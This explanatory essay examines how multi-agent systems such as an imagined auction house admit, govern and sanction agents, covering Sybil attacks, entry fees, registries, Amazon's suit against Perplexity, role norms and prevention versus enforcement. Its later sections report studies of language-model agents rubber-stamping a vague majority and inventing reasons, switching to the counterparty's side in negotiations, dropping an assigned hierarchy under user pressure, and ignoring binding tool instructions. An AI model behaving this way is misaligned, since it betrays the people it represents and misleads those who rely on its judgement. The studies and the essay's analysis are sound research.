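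Cooperation can survive this if established players treat every new name badly for a while, so that a cheat who changes names has to go through the bad treatment again. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, because established players can't tell them apart from cheats with new names. Friedman and Resnick prove that, when players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation.

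A cheat can also use many names at once. John Douceur called this a Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which is about peer-to-peer networks. These networks often protect a file by storing copies on several machines, but this fails if one person runs all the machines under different names. At an auction, a seller might register five more agents and have them bid up the price of its own table.

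Without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can try to check that each one belongs to a different participant by giving each a task that uses up computing power, storage or bandwidth. Douceur shows that an attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest participant the system wants to admit can still pass as at least $\lfloor \rho \rfloor$ participants ($\rho$ rounded down). If the task is easy enough for a phone, someone with 10,000 times a phone's computing power can pass as 10,000 agents. If the system does not test all the identities at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same machines to pass as any number of participants. Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions.

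ClawHub requires publishers' GitHub accounts to be at least one week old, but a publisher it removed could return after a week with a new account, or sooner with one prepared in advance. Preparing a hundred accounts also requires no longer a wait than preparing one, because the waiting periods can run at the same time.

### What an entry fee can do

Friedman and Resnick also consider charging for entry. Suppose honest trade earns an agent 3 per round and cheating earns it 10. The auction house detects every cheat and expels it at the end of the round, but the cheat can return under a new name by paying a fee $f$. Since the house can't tell a returning cheat from a newcomer, every agent that enters has to pay $f$.

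An agent that means to stay can earn 3 in a round by trading honestly, or $10 - f$ by cheating and then buying a new name. Cheating stops paying when

$$10 - f < 3, \quad \text{that is, when } f > 7.$$

The agent's plans for leaving complicate this. The table gives the total earnings, after fees, from five different plans.

| What the agent does | No fee | Fee of 8 | Fee of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
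| Trades honestly for two rounds, then leaves | 6 | −2 | −5 |
| Trades honestly for ten rounds, then leaves | 30 | 22 | 19 |
| Cheats in ten rounds, entering anew for each | 100 | 20 | −10 |
| Cheats once, then leaves | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| Trades honestly for nine rounds, cheats in the tenth, then leaves | 37 | 29 | 26 |

With a fee of 8, repeated cheating earns less than honest trade over the same ten rounds. But the fee also shuts out an honest agent that wants only two rounds, since it would pay 8 to earn 6. Agent A is such an agent, with one table to sell and one to buy. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that fees exclude people who would gain little from taking part.

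Worse, an agent that enters, cheats once and leaves still makes a profit of 2. So among agents on short visits, this fee keeps out the honest ones and lets in the cheats. A fee of 11 deters agents that plan to cheat once and leave, but an honest agent then needs at least four rounds to make a profit.

No entry fee changes the last row's advantage over honest trade. By the tenth round the agent has already paid the fee and doesn't plan to come back, so cheating still gains it 7. A deposit that the house returns to honest agents when they leave would work better here, although A might not be able to afford one.

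Friedman and Resnick also propose giving people names that are free but cannot be replaced. A trusted body would certify one name per person for each market, using encryption so that even that body could not tell whose name it was. Honest newcomers would then pay nothing, and a cheat could not return to the same market under a new name. However, someone must be able to tell applicants apart. This is feasible for people, who have bodies and passports, but a program can be copied in seconds. A limit on names therefore makes sense only if it applies to the agents' owners.

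### Leaving the system

An auction house also needs rules about leaving, because an agent on its way out has little to fear from expulsion. The simplest is that a buyer may not drop its role before paying. In the notation of the gatekeeper's norm, for a buyer $b$ and an item $i$:

$$F_{buyer}\big(leave(b) \;\big|\; won(b, i) \wedge \neg paid(b, i)\big)$$

Under this norm, a buyer may not leave if it has won an item and has not paid for it. But the highest bidder has not won anything until the auctioneer closes the sale, so it could leave just before then and avoid having to pay. The auction house would have to add that a buyer may not leave while it holds the highest bid. It would also need to record when each agent took up and gave up each role, since a bid might arrive moments after the bidder resigned.

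No such rule can stop a program from going silent. But under the rule, if A stops responding after winning the table, it is still a buyer and still owes the house €300. Whether the house gets the money depends on whether it knows who owns A.

Expulsion should not cancel debts either. Otherwise a buyer that regretted its bid could deliberately break a minor rule, get expelled and owe nothing. But the house should revoke the expelled agent's access token at once, so that neither the agent nor anyone who has stolen the token can keep trading in its name.

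An exit rule can also be too strict. If A wins the new table and the old one doesn't sell, A cannot pay, so under the norm it can never leave. The house could set a deadline after which it cancels the sale, keeps any deposit, offers the table again and lets A go. Such a provision matters to entrants too, because an owner who doesn't know how to get an agent out may decide not to send it in.

### Registries and credentials

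If every auction house and shop checks every agent itself, agents have to answer the same questions repeatedly. A shared registry can do part of this checking once. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes such a registry, which covers agents and the tools and skills they use. The registry has reached the stage of a prototype and a public pilot.

Each agent has a public identifier and a private key, which the agent's side keeps and uses to sign messages. Admission and use then go as follows:

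1. A registrar checks the evidence that the agent's provider submits.
2. A central service called Root examines the submission again. It accepts or rejects this particular version of the agent's identity, and it rejects, for example, records that someone has tampered with and submissions from unauthorised registrars.
3. Root publishes a signed record of each version it accepts.
4. Discovery services, which work like search engines for agents, list the accepted agents. Each may list only agents in the fields for which it has authorisation, so a service for manufacturing agents can't list medical ones merely because it has found their details.
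5. Before two agents do business, the one that receives a request checks the other's record and signature. The signature covers the content of the request, the time and a number that is valid only once, so that nobody can copy a genuine request and send it again.

The registrars and discovery services need authorisation too. A committee can decide which of them are in good standing, and a blockchain records the decisions. Root then issues each approved service a credential, a signed statement of what the service may do. A registrar needs both good standing and a valid credential, so the committee can withdraw a registrar's authority before its credential expires.

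For the auction house, such a registry would largely solve the problem of imitation, because the house could be confident that the agent calling itself A really was A and that its registration was current. The house would not learn from the registry whether A pays its debts, since Xu limits it to identity, status and origin and leaves the agents' work to other systems.

Whether a registry would keep out an expelled cheat depends on what information the registrars require. If one company can register as many agents as it likes, a cheat can return with a new identifier and valid papers. To prevent this, the records would have to name the kind of identifiable party that Reid and colleagues call for, and the auction house would have to ban owners as well as agents. Root is the kind of central authority that Douceur thought necessary, but Xu also envisages links between separately governed registries.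 If the auction house accepted agents from all of them, an expelled cheat could return through whichever registrar checked least carefully.

Walmart's arrangement needs no new registry because every agent is linked to the account of a known customer. This suits a shop that already has accounts for millions of people. It would be less useful to a new auction house, or to agents that deal with each other directly.

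### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

In each of these arrangements the agent applies for admission. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is a harder case because Perplexity's agent entered through its customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself. The agent is an optional assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can log into a user's Amazon account, search for products and order them.

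Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the site's public pages, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon claimed that Perplexity's AI agent, Comet, did neither and that it could not distinguish Comet's visits from a person's. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone.

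Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it said that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements. The motive is plausible, since Amazon earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. But it does not show that the security concerns were a pretext, since Amazon could have had both reasons.

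Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. The federal law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and a claim like Amazon's requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts. The judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even when the customer had given theirs. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it took effect.

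The central question in the appeal was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity had, because Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity compared the assistant to ordinary browser features that act for a user, such as one that fills in an address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's site, because Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its argument that the assistant might not choose the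 best price or product.

In effect, the court treated the assistant as a tool of a customer whom Amazon had already admitted. This view has some merit, at least if Amazon only needs someone to hold responsible. The customer has a name, a payment card and an account worth keeping, which is more than most registries could establish about an agent.

But Amazon opened the account for a human shopper and never had the chance to assess the agent. Its terms also give it little power over the agent's maker. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that the terms are an agreement with the shopper, not with Meta. If Amazon enforces them by closing the account, it punishes its own customer.

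Amazon also cannot exclude an agent like Muse by listing it in robots.txt, a file in which websites name automated visitors and the pages each should avoid. In September 2026 Amazon's file asked 99 named agents to stay away from the entire site. Muse has no name of its own to list. It uses an ordinary browser, and Meta says its visits will appear as the user's activity. Search Engine Journal notes that even a named agent can ignore the file, because nothing in it enforces the request.

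Amazon can reasonably answer the charge that it wants special treatment. The Paypers reports that Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, which orders from other companies' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Other platforms have set different limits on agents. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, confirmed in September that Muse would be able to complete purchases through it.

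The August ruling assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success under the two anti-hacking laws and left open claims based on contract or other wrongs. Cooley adds that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers communicate directly with the website. The law on admission may therefore depend on technical details that customers never see.

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about what Perplexity's own employees did might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December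 the judge had dismissed parts of the complaint but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

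## What an entrant takes on: roles and their norms

When the auction house admits agent A as a buyer, A takes on a role that somebody else wrote. In *Enacting and Deacting Roles in Agent Programming* (2004), Mehdi Dastani, Birna van Riemsdijk and colleagues proposed that programmers define a role by the information an agent receives when it takes the role up, the objectives it should achieve, and the conditional rules it must follow. A buyer at the auction house might receive the catalogue and the payment details. Its objective is to complete the purchase of whatever it wins, and its rules include bidding above the previous bid and paying within an hour of winning.

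### Coherent and consistent roles

A badly written role may be impossible to carry out. Suppose that a buyer had to pay within an hour of winning but could not pay until the table arrived, which takes a day. No winner could ever comply. A role is coherent if there is at least one way to carry it out. To put this more formally, let $B(r)$ be the set of possible courses of events in which an agent achieves the objectives of role $r$ and breaks none of its rules. The role is coherent if $B(r)$ is not empty. Two roles are consistent if a single course of events can satisfy both:

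$$B(r_1) \cap B(r_2) \neq \emptyset$$

Two roles can each be coherent but inconsistent with each other. If an auctioneer may not have a stake in any sale, for example, no agent can be an auctioneer and a buyer at the same time. Artikis and Sergot suggest setting the entry conditions for two such roles so that no agent can meet both. This only works if an agent must keep meeting the conditions while it holds the role. Otherwise an agent with nothing to sell could become an auctioneer and later put its own goods up for sale.

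A's roles of seller and buyer are consistent because A could sell its old table and then buy the new one. Consistency only means that this is possible. The outcome depends on what other agents bid, so A could hold both roles and still lack the money to buy the new table.

### From registration to departure

Dastani and colleagues describe four things an agent can do with a role. It enacts the role by adopting the role's information, objectives and rules. It activates the role when it starts to act on them, and deactivates it when it turns to something else. Finally, it can drop the role altogether. If A attends to one role at a time, its visit might go like this:

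| What A does | Customer | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Active | Not held | Not held |
| Lists the old table | Inactive | Active | Not held |
| Browses the catalogue while it waits | Active | Inactive | Not held |
| Sells the old table and hands it over | Inactive | Active | Not held |
| Drops the seller role and bids for the new table | Inactive | Dropped | Active |
| Wins, pays €300 and drops the buyer role | Active | Dropped | Dropped |
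| Closes its account | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

This order keeps A from owing money it does not have, provided the old table fetches enough.

Enacting or dropping a role changes A's standing with the auction house, which has to record the change. A activates and deactivates its roles internally, where the house cannot see it, so this should not affect what A owes. If somebody buys the old table while A is bidding, A still has to deliver it on time, even though its seller role is inactive.

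### Capabilities, rights and the contract

The OperA framework separates the capabilities an agent must bring to a role from the rights it gains from that role. The four kinds of capability are performing actions, perceiving the surroundings, communicating and achieving goals. A buyer, for example, must be able to make a payment, read the current price, send a bid and complete a purchase, and the gatekeeper tries to check this at entry. In return, the buyer might gain access to reports on the condition of the furniture, and the auctioneer has to consider its bids. If the house expels A, A loses these rights but keeps its capabilities. It can still send a message that looks exactly like a bid, but the message has no effect.

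A role's objectives also differ from the agent's own goals. A's goal is to replace a table within its owner's budget, while the buyer role's objective is to complete purchases. A takes the role because completing a purchase will serve its goal. The two can conflict after A wins, if it finds an identical table elsewhere for less. Buying the cheaper table would then serve A's goal better, but the role's objective is still to complete the first purchase.

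A social contract, which Dignum and colleagues compared to a labour contract, joins the agent to the role. In OperA the gatekeeper can negotiate the contract's terms, so two agents may hold the same role under different contracts. For instance, A's contract could make its bids count only once its old table has sold. This would solve A's problem without changing the buyer role for everyone else, but A might miss the table it wants.

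Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, assume that entrants accept a system's norms voluntarily, since they can always stay away or leave. The assumption is more convincing for entry than for exit, because a buyer with an unpaid debt may have no right to leave and a seller may have no other market to go to.

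### How norms work

An obligation is something an agent must do, a prohibition is something it must not do, and a permission is something it may do. Derakhshan and colleagues note that any one of these can define the other two. Using $O$ for obligatory, $F$ for forbidden, $P$ for permitted and $\neg$ for "not",

$$O\alpha \Leftrightarrow F\neg\alpha \Leftrightarrow \neg P\neg\alpha$$

If $\alpha$ is paying, then "A must pay" means the same as "A is forbidden not to pay" and "A has no permission not to pay". It also follows that A may do whatever the house does not forbid. On this reading, an auction house that forgot to forbid sellers to bid on their own goods would have permitted them to do so.

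Most norms apply only under certain conditions. OperA's developers wrote the following one for their simulated robots, some of which search rooms for coloured blocks:

$$F_{searcher}\big(enter(Room) \;\big|\; occupied(Room)\big)$$

Under this norm, a searcher must not enter a room while it is occupied. As in the gatekeeper's norm, the bar means "if" and the subscript gives the role that the norm binds, so this one does not apply to a robot that only delivers blocks. $Room$ can be any room, but it must be the same one in both places.

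The buyer's duty to pay can take the same form, with a deadline:

$$O_{buyer}\big(pay(b, i) \text{ by } t + 60 \;\big|\; won(b, i) \text{ at } t\big)$$

Here $b$ is the buyer, $i$ is the item and $t$ is the time in minutes. This norm is in the rulebook but requires nothing of A until the auctioneer closes a sale to A, which activates it. A fulfils the obligation by paying within the hour and violates it if the hour passes without payment. The obligation may also expire before either happens, for example if the house cancels the sale.

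The searchers' prohibition, by contrast, becomes active when a robot enters a room and expires when the room is empty again. A second searcher violates it by entering in between, but can do nothing to fulfil it early.

Artikis and Sergot follow an obligation through a simulated run of NetBill, a protocol for selling digital information. At time 22 a consumer accepts a merchant's price of 23 for a book, which creates an obligation to pay. At time 25 the consumer tries to resign from its role, but the resignation has no effect while the debt is outstanding. At time 28 it sends 13, which leaves the obligation in force because only a payment of at least the agreed price discharges it. At time 32 the deadline passes and the consumer is in violation, although it has paid more than half the price. The merchant might well have preferred to take the 13, but whether a partial payment counts depends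 on how the designer defines fulfilment.

Norms also differ in how much an agent can gain by breaking them. The types below come from Derakhshan and colleagues, with examples adapted to the auction house.

| Type of norm | Example | Temptation to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Everyone quotes prices in euros | Hardly any, since a lone deviator only causes confusion |
| Constitutive | A signed message with an item number and an amount counts as a bid | None, because a message without them is simply not a bid |
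| Procedural | Sellers upload photographs before listing an item | Saving time |
| Cooperation | Every seller contributes to the cost of the catalogue | Each seller is better off if only the others pay |
| Substantive | Sellers must not describe a damaged table as sound | A gain at somebody else's expense |

The categories overlap, and Derakhshan and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. The list suggests that an auction house needs sanctions mainly for the last two types, because agents usually have their own reasons to follow the others.

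### Ability, permission and power

Constitutive norms determine which acts have an official result. Suppose that A has the highest bid and sends everyone in the auction the message "sold". A can physically do this, and there may be no rule against it, but no sale results because only the auctioneer has the institutional power to make one. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, the philosopher John Searle gives the general form of such rules as "X counts as Y in context C". Here X is the auctioneer's message, Y is a sale, and C is the open auction.

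Power is also separate from permission. Artikis and Sergot borrow the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he marries them without the promise, the church may punish him, but the couple are still married. An auctioneer might likewise close a sale ten seconds before the rules allow. Depending on the auction house's rules, the sale could be valid and the auctioneer in breach, or there could be no sale.

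NetBill's designer has to make the same choice about unsolicited offers. In one version of the rules, a merchant that has already sent a consumer ten unsolicited offers may not send another. It still has the power to make offers, so the consumer can accept the eleventh and hold the merchant to it. In another version, merchants have the power to make offers only to consumers who have asked. An unsolicited offer within the limit is permitted, but it is only an advertisement, and accepting it creates no contract. The first version better protects consumers who like the offer, and the second better protects careless merchants.

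This matters more for agents that negotiate in ordinary language. If A writes "I could probably go to €250", the auction house needs a rule about whether that is a bid. If any clear expression of interest counted, A could accidentally commit its owner to a purchase. Counting only signed messages in a fixed format would protect the owner from casual remarks.

### When a role is fulfilled

The easiest test of whether an agent has fulfilled its role is whether it has broken any norms. An auction house can check this using its own records, but a registered buyer that never bids would pass. A stricter test is whether the agent achieved the role's objectives, but this is sometimes unfair, since a seller whose table attracts no bids may have done nothing wrong.

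Both tests have trouble with a seller that registers a second agent as a buyer and uses it to push up the price of its own table. Suppose the house has a norm that no seller may bid on its own goods. According to the register, the second agent is not the seller, so the norm never becomes active. Each identity, taken separately, has a clean record. The house could compare owners instead:

$$F_{buyer}\big(bid(b, i) \;\big|\; owner(b) = owner(seller(i))\big)$$

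This catches the second agent if the register correctly records who owns it. But it also catches a large company whose Leeds office is selling desks while its London office's agent innocently tries to buy some, and it misses a seller who asks a friend to bid. The wrong in each dishonest case is bidding on the table without wanting it, and the house cannot observe what a bidder wants. It can only look for signs, such as an agent that keeps bidding on one seller's goods and rarely wins. Still, the owner is a better target than the agent for norms about conflicts of interest, because the owner has the conflict.

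An agent can also follow every rule of its role and still defeat the role's purpose. Suppose the auction house appoints an outside agent as a valuer, which must read four inspectors' reports, give reasons and submit a price by noon. If the valuer always adopts the majority's view and then makes up plausible reasons, it breaks no rule. But the house wanted the valuer's own judgement, and could have counted the inspectors' votes itself.

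Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight language models for this kind of failure. In one experiment, an agent played the area chair of a scientific conference, who reads a paper, its four reviews and the authors' reply, and recommends acceptance or rejection. A second agent then made the final decision from the same material and the recommendation. For each of 118 real papers, the experimenters wrote three vague reviews arguing against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review supporting it.

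The final decision went with the vague majority 48% of the time. Given only the paper, the same models disagreed with the conference 31% of the time, so the reviews account for only about 17 of those 48 percentage points. This difference was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. The conference's decision is only a point of reference and may sometimes have been wrong.

The second agent was little help because it agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. If an auction house appointed a similar agent to check its valuer, the two might give the same valuation.

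When the experimenters told them to decide independently and not to count votes, the agents followed the vague majority only 28% of the time, and the excess disappeared. However, the instruction also reduced agreement with the majority from 99% to 91% when the majority's reviews were the detailed ones and supported the conference's decision, so some of the improvement may have come from agents simply disagreeing more often.

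Xie and colleagues tested two other duties. Agents playing judges had to check lawyers' statements against the record. They repeated a planted error as fact in only 2.9% of rulings, though they may have remembered some of the cases. Agents playing the chairs of parliamentary committees had to include the limitations of any witness's claim they cited, such as a small sample. They left out both of a claim's limitations 47% of the time, or 33% when told of the duty. The committee figures are better for comparing models than as absolute rates, because three people who annotated a sample put the rate anywhere from 14% to 85%.

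The pattern is at least encouraging for rules that an agent can check against a record. An auction house could turn part of the valuer's purpose into such rules, for example by requiring the valuer to quote every defect that an inspector reported. The auction house would still need another way to judge the quality of the valuation.

An agent can also break a rule and still achieve its purpose. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes models that are told to use a calculator but do simple sums themselves and get them right. A designer might consider this sensible or alarming, depending on whether the calculator was compulsory or only recommended. The paper recommends replacing a single long prompt with more structured policies that mark which instructions are binding. Such marking would also help in an auction house's rulebook, where "sellers should upload good photographs" could be a condition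 of sale or only advice.

### Discovering the norms in force

So far A has had a rulebook to read. In *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016), Huang, Ruan and colleagues asked whether a newcomer could work out the norms by watching and taking part. The newcomer knows which norm systems are possible and has to find out which one applies.

In their example, several consumers keep ordering from a producer that can fill one order at a time. The producer may have to serve them in a fixed rotation or in the order in which they asked. If every consumer places a new order as soon as it has received the last one, both rules produce the same sequence, so the newcomer could not learn which rule is in force by watching, however long it watched.

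A newcomer that can cancel an order and place it again can find out whether the system uses a queue or a rotation. In a queue it loses its place to consumers that ordered in the meantime, while in a rotation it keeps its usual turn. But a newcomer that never tries this will not learn the rule. Changing the rotation so that it skips every other consumer makes the two systems look different to a newcomer, whatever it does.

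A designer might therefore want to know whether every newcomer will eventually recognise the norms, however it behaves, or at least whether a clever one could. Huang and colleagues prove that the first, stronger guarantee is easier to check. An algorithm can check it in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. The algorithm only has to look for two endless histories, under different norms, that the newcomer cannot tell apart.

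Checking whether a clever newcomer could succeed is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. The algorithm has to track which situations the newcomer has not yet ruled out, and there may be exponentially many combinations of them.

These results concern a designer with a complete description of the system, and they do not show how long A would have to watch. Size here means the number of possible states, which grows very quickly as agents join. Huang and colleagues also assume that existing members always comply, but in a real auction, A might see three buyers pay late and conclude that late payment is allowed.

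Publishing the rules is therefore much better than leaving entrants to infer them, especially now that agents can read ordinary prose. Observation is still useful where practice differs from the rulebook. If the house has always accepted same-day payment, an agent that thinks the one-hour deadline is enforced may turn down purchases it could have made.

### How well language-model agents keep to their roles

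Dastani and colleagues describe agents that store their beliefs, goals and rules as explicit data, so an agent changes this data when it enacts a role. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) argues that agents built on such models therefore lack inherent persistence, and that small changes in the wording of their input can disturb their behaviour. So the surrounding program has to supply the role again at every step, and the model has to keep giving it enough weight.

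A language model sometimes abandons the role it was given. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customers' agents negotiate with sellers' agents over cars, hotel rooms and industrial supplies. In one conversation, the customer's agent began proposing packages as though it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted. The researchers use "echoing" to mean that an agent drops its own role and takes on its partner's. The rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the type of sale, and customers' agents were more prone to it than sellers' agents.

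About 93% of conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those. An auction house that measured success by the number of completed sales would therefore miss the problem, though a customer who had paid for a room on the hotel's terms might notice it.

Echoing began at about the seventh or eighth turn on average. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations, only slightly less than the 37.7% for other models. Telling the agent that it represented only the customer's interests did not stop the models most prone to echoing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations whatever its instructions. But GPT-5 echoed in only 2% to 10%, depending on the type of sale. These rates may be out of date, since all of the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the differences between models suggest that training can reduce echoing a lot.

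Shekkizhar and colleagues had more success when they required each message to include a separate field stating the agent's role. Echoing then fell to about 9%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 70%, because it covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models; the Gemini models could not reliably produce the format. An auction house could still adopt the measure easily, since it can reject messages without the field and needs no access to the agents. The measure would probably matter most for long negotiations over private sales, because an agent that only sends bids has less opportunity to forget which side it is on.

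Agents also leave their roles when the role conflicts with what their user wants. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests models against different kinds of user behaviour, found that breaches occurred in such conflicts. One web agent stopped respecting the hierarchy it worked under when an employee built up a rapport with it and tried to steer it. The auction house faces the same risk because it writes the buyer role but is not A's user. If A's owner changes their mind after the sale and tells A not to pay, A may well obey its owner.

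An agent is sometimes right to leave its role. When models played the antagonist in a game, the open-weight models stayed in the role after the player gave a safety signal, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stepped out of it. A well-designed role should specify when an agent ought to stop playing it.

Training can make agents keep to their roles much more closely. In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou and Yang (2026) worked with ChatDev, a system in which agents with different roles develop software together. They measured how closely each agent's behaviour matched its own role description and those of the others, and used these measurements to fine-tune the models. The rate at which agents overstepped their roles fell from 46.4% to 8.4% with a Qwen model and from 43.4% to 0.2% with a Llama model.

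The task success rate rose much less, from 67.7% to 69.1% with Qwen and from 61.7% to 67.6% with Llama. An auction house cannot retrain the agents that visit it, so it would have to rely on their owners to retrain them. An owner who cares only about getting the table may not think this gain is worth the expense.

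## Preventing violations or punishing them

An auction house can't retrain A, but it can build its software so that A's attempts to break a rule fail, or it can let A break the rule and then impose a consequence. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot drew this distinction for computer systems in 1993. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues explain in *Regulated MAS* that prevention makes an agent unable to violate a rule, as if it were a law of physics, while regulation leaves the agent able to violate the rule and tries to ensure that it chooses not to. Many authors call prevention "regimentation" and use "enforcement" only for detecting and punishing violations.

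The house can only prevent violations that happen inside its own software. It handles every bid, so it can discard one that is too low. But A's money is in its owner's bank account and the old table is in its owner's dining room, so the house cannot physically make A pay or deliver. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank, which can make sure that no account is overdrawn but can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account contains.

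An operator can sometimes bring more of a transaction under the software's control. If buyers had to deposit money with the auction house before bidding, the software could transfer €300 as soon as A won, and A could not default. But that would exclude agents like A, which can't pay in advance.

### How an electronic institution blocks messages

In an electronic institution, agents act only by sending messages. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) describes how AMELI, a program that runs such institutions, decides which messages to let through. Each message has a type (such as "request", "promise" or "declare"), a speaker, a hearer, a content and a time. The designer draws each activity, such as the auction or the payment, as a graph called a "scene". The points are the scene's possible states, and the arrows are the messages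 that move it from one state to another. The designer specifies which role may send each message and which may receive it, how many agents may play each role, and which scenes lead to which others.

AMELI gives every entrant a "governor", a piece of software that belongs to the institution and passes on the entrant's messages. The governor forwards a message only if it matches an arrow that leads out of the scene's current state. A very simple auction scene might look like this:

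| Current state | Message that the governors forward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The auctioneer opens an item at a starting price | Bidding |
| Bidding | A buyer offers more than the current price | Bidding |
| Bidding | The auctioneer declares the item sold to the highest bidder | Sold |
| Sold | The auctioneer moves on to the next item | Waiting |

If A sends the message "sold" during the bidding, its governor blocks the message because no arrow lets a buyer send it. The governor also blocks a bid that arrives after the sale has closed.

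The governor can only check what the graph describes. A seller that describes a damaged table as undamaged still sends a well-formed message, and so does a seller's friend who bids on the table without wanting it. The designer also has to foresee every legitimate move. If two buyers want to share a set of chairs and the graph has no message for a joint bid, they can't make one, even if the seller would welcome it.

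Prevention can also slow a system down. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum imagine a postal service whose couriers wait while each customer opens the parcel and confirms that the contents are intact. This would prevent customers from being left with damaged goods, but every customer would have to be at home, and each courier would deliver far fewer parcels. For most goods, a refund afterwards is more convenient.

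Prevention has the advantage of not depending on how the agents think. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tests this in a simulated mining settlement, where an institution compares each attempted act with the state of the simulated world and accepts or refuses it. The five inhabitants had duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. In separate experiments, the researchers disabled part of the inhabitants' reasoning, reset them mid-task, replaced them all with a language model, and fed them false information. The inhabitants' productivity changed greatly, but the institution never accepted an invalid act. Inhabitants that trusted the false information wasted roughly 900 actions per run, and the institution refused all 5,455 of the resulting attempts.

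The test with the language model was less demanding because all 2,581 of the model's claims to have completed a duty were true, so the institution had no false claims from it to reject. Each condition had only three runs, and none included a capable agent trying to get around the institution. The results show that the barrier stopped confused agents, which matters for an auction house, but they provide little evidence about agents determined to cheat.

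Naftaly Minsky's law-governed interaction is a decentralised form of prevention. Each agent sends and receives messages through a controller, and all the controllers apply the same set of rules, which Minsky calls a law. A controller forwards or blocks each message based on the law and a record of its own agent's earlier messages, without needing a central server or access to the agent's code. If the law forbids buyers to commit more than they have deposited, a buyer's controller can add up the buyer's outstanding bids and block any bid that would exceed the limit. A rule that each bid must exceed the last is harder to enforce, because the controller has to get other agents' bids from the messages its buyer receives. The scheme also fails if agents can bypass their controllers, so someone has to vouch for the controllers, though the market needs no central operator.

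### From a breach to a penalty

Punishing a violation takes more steps than preventing one. The system has to detect the violation, find out which agent was responsible, decide on a response and carry it out.

To detect violations, Aldewereld and colleagues turn each norm into a description of a situation that must not occur. For the buyer's duty to pay within 60 minutes, the description could be:

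$$won(b,i,t) \,\wedge\, now > t+60 \,\wedge\, \neg\exists t' \le t+60 : paid(b,i,t') \;\Rightarrow\; violation(b,i)$$

Here buyer $b$ won item $i$ at time $t$, more than 60 minutes have passed, and there is no time $t'$ within the hour at which $b$ paid. The institution's software compares this description with its record of messages. If A won the table at 14:00 and the record contains no payment by 15:00, the software registers a violation. Without a deadline, there would be no moment at which A had failed to pay.

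Noriega and colleagues point out that prohibitions are harder to monitor than obligations. A buyer that has paid has good reason to show the receipt, but a seller that has arranged fake bids is unlikely to report them. The auction house could watch everything, make random checks, or wait for complaints. Grossi and colleagues note that somebody has to verify complaints, so the institution then needs something like a court.

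Next, the house has to establish who was responsible, because the agent that broke the norm isn't always to blame. A's payment may be late because the payment service was down, or a thief may have used A's stolen access token to place the bid. The house also has to trace the agent to its owner. Noriega and colleagues regard agents in commerce as representatives, like an accountant who prepares a tax return, and hold that the person represented should normally bear the consequences.

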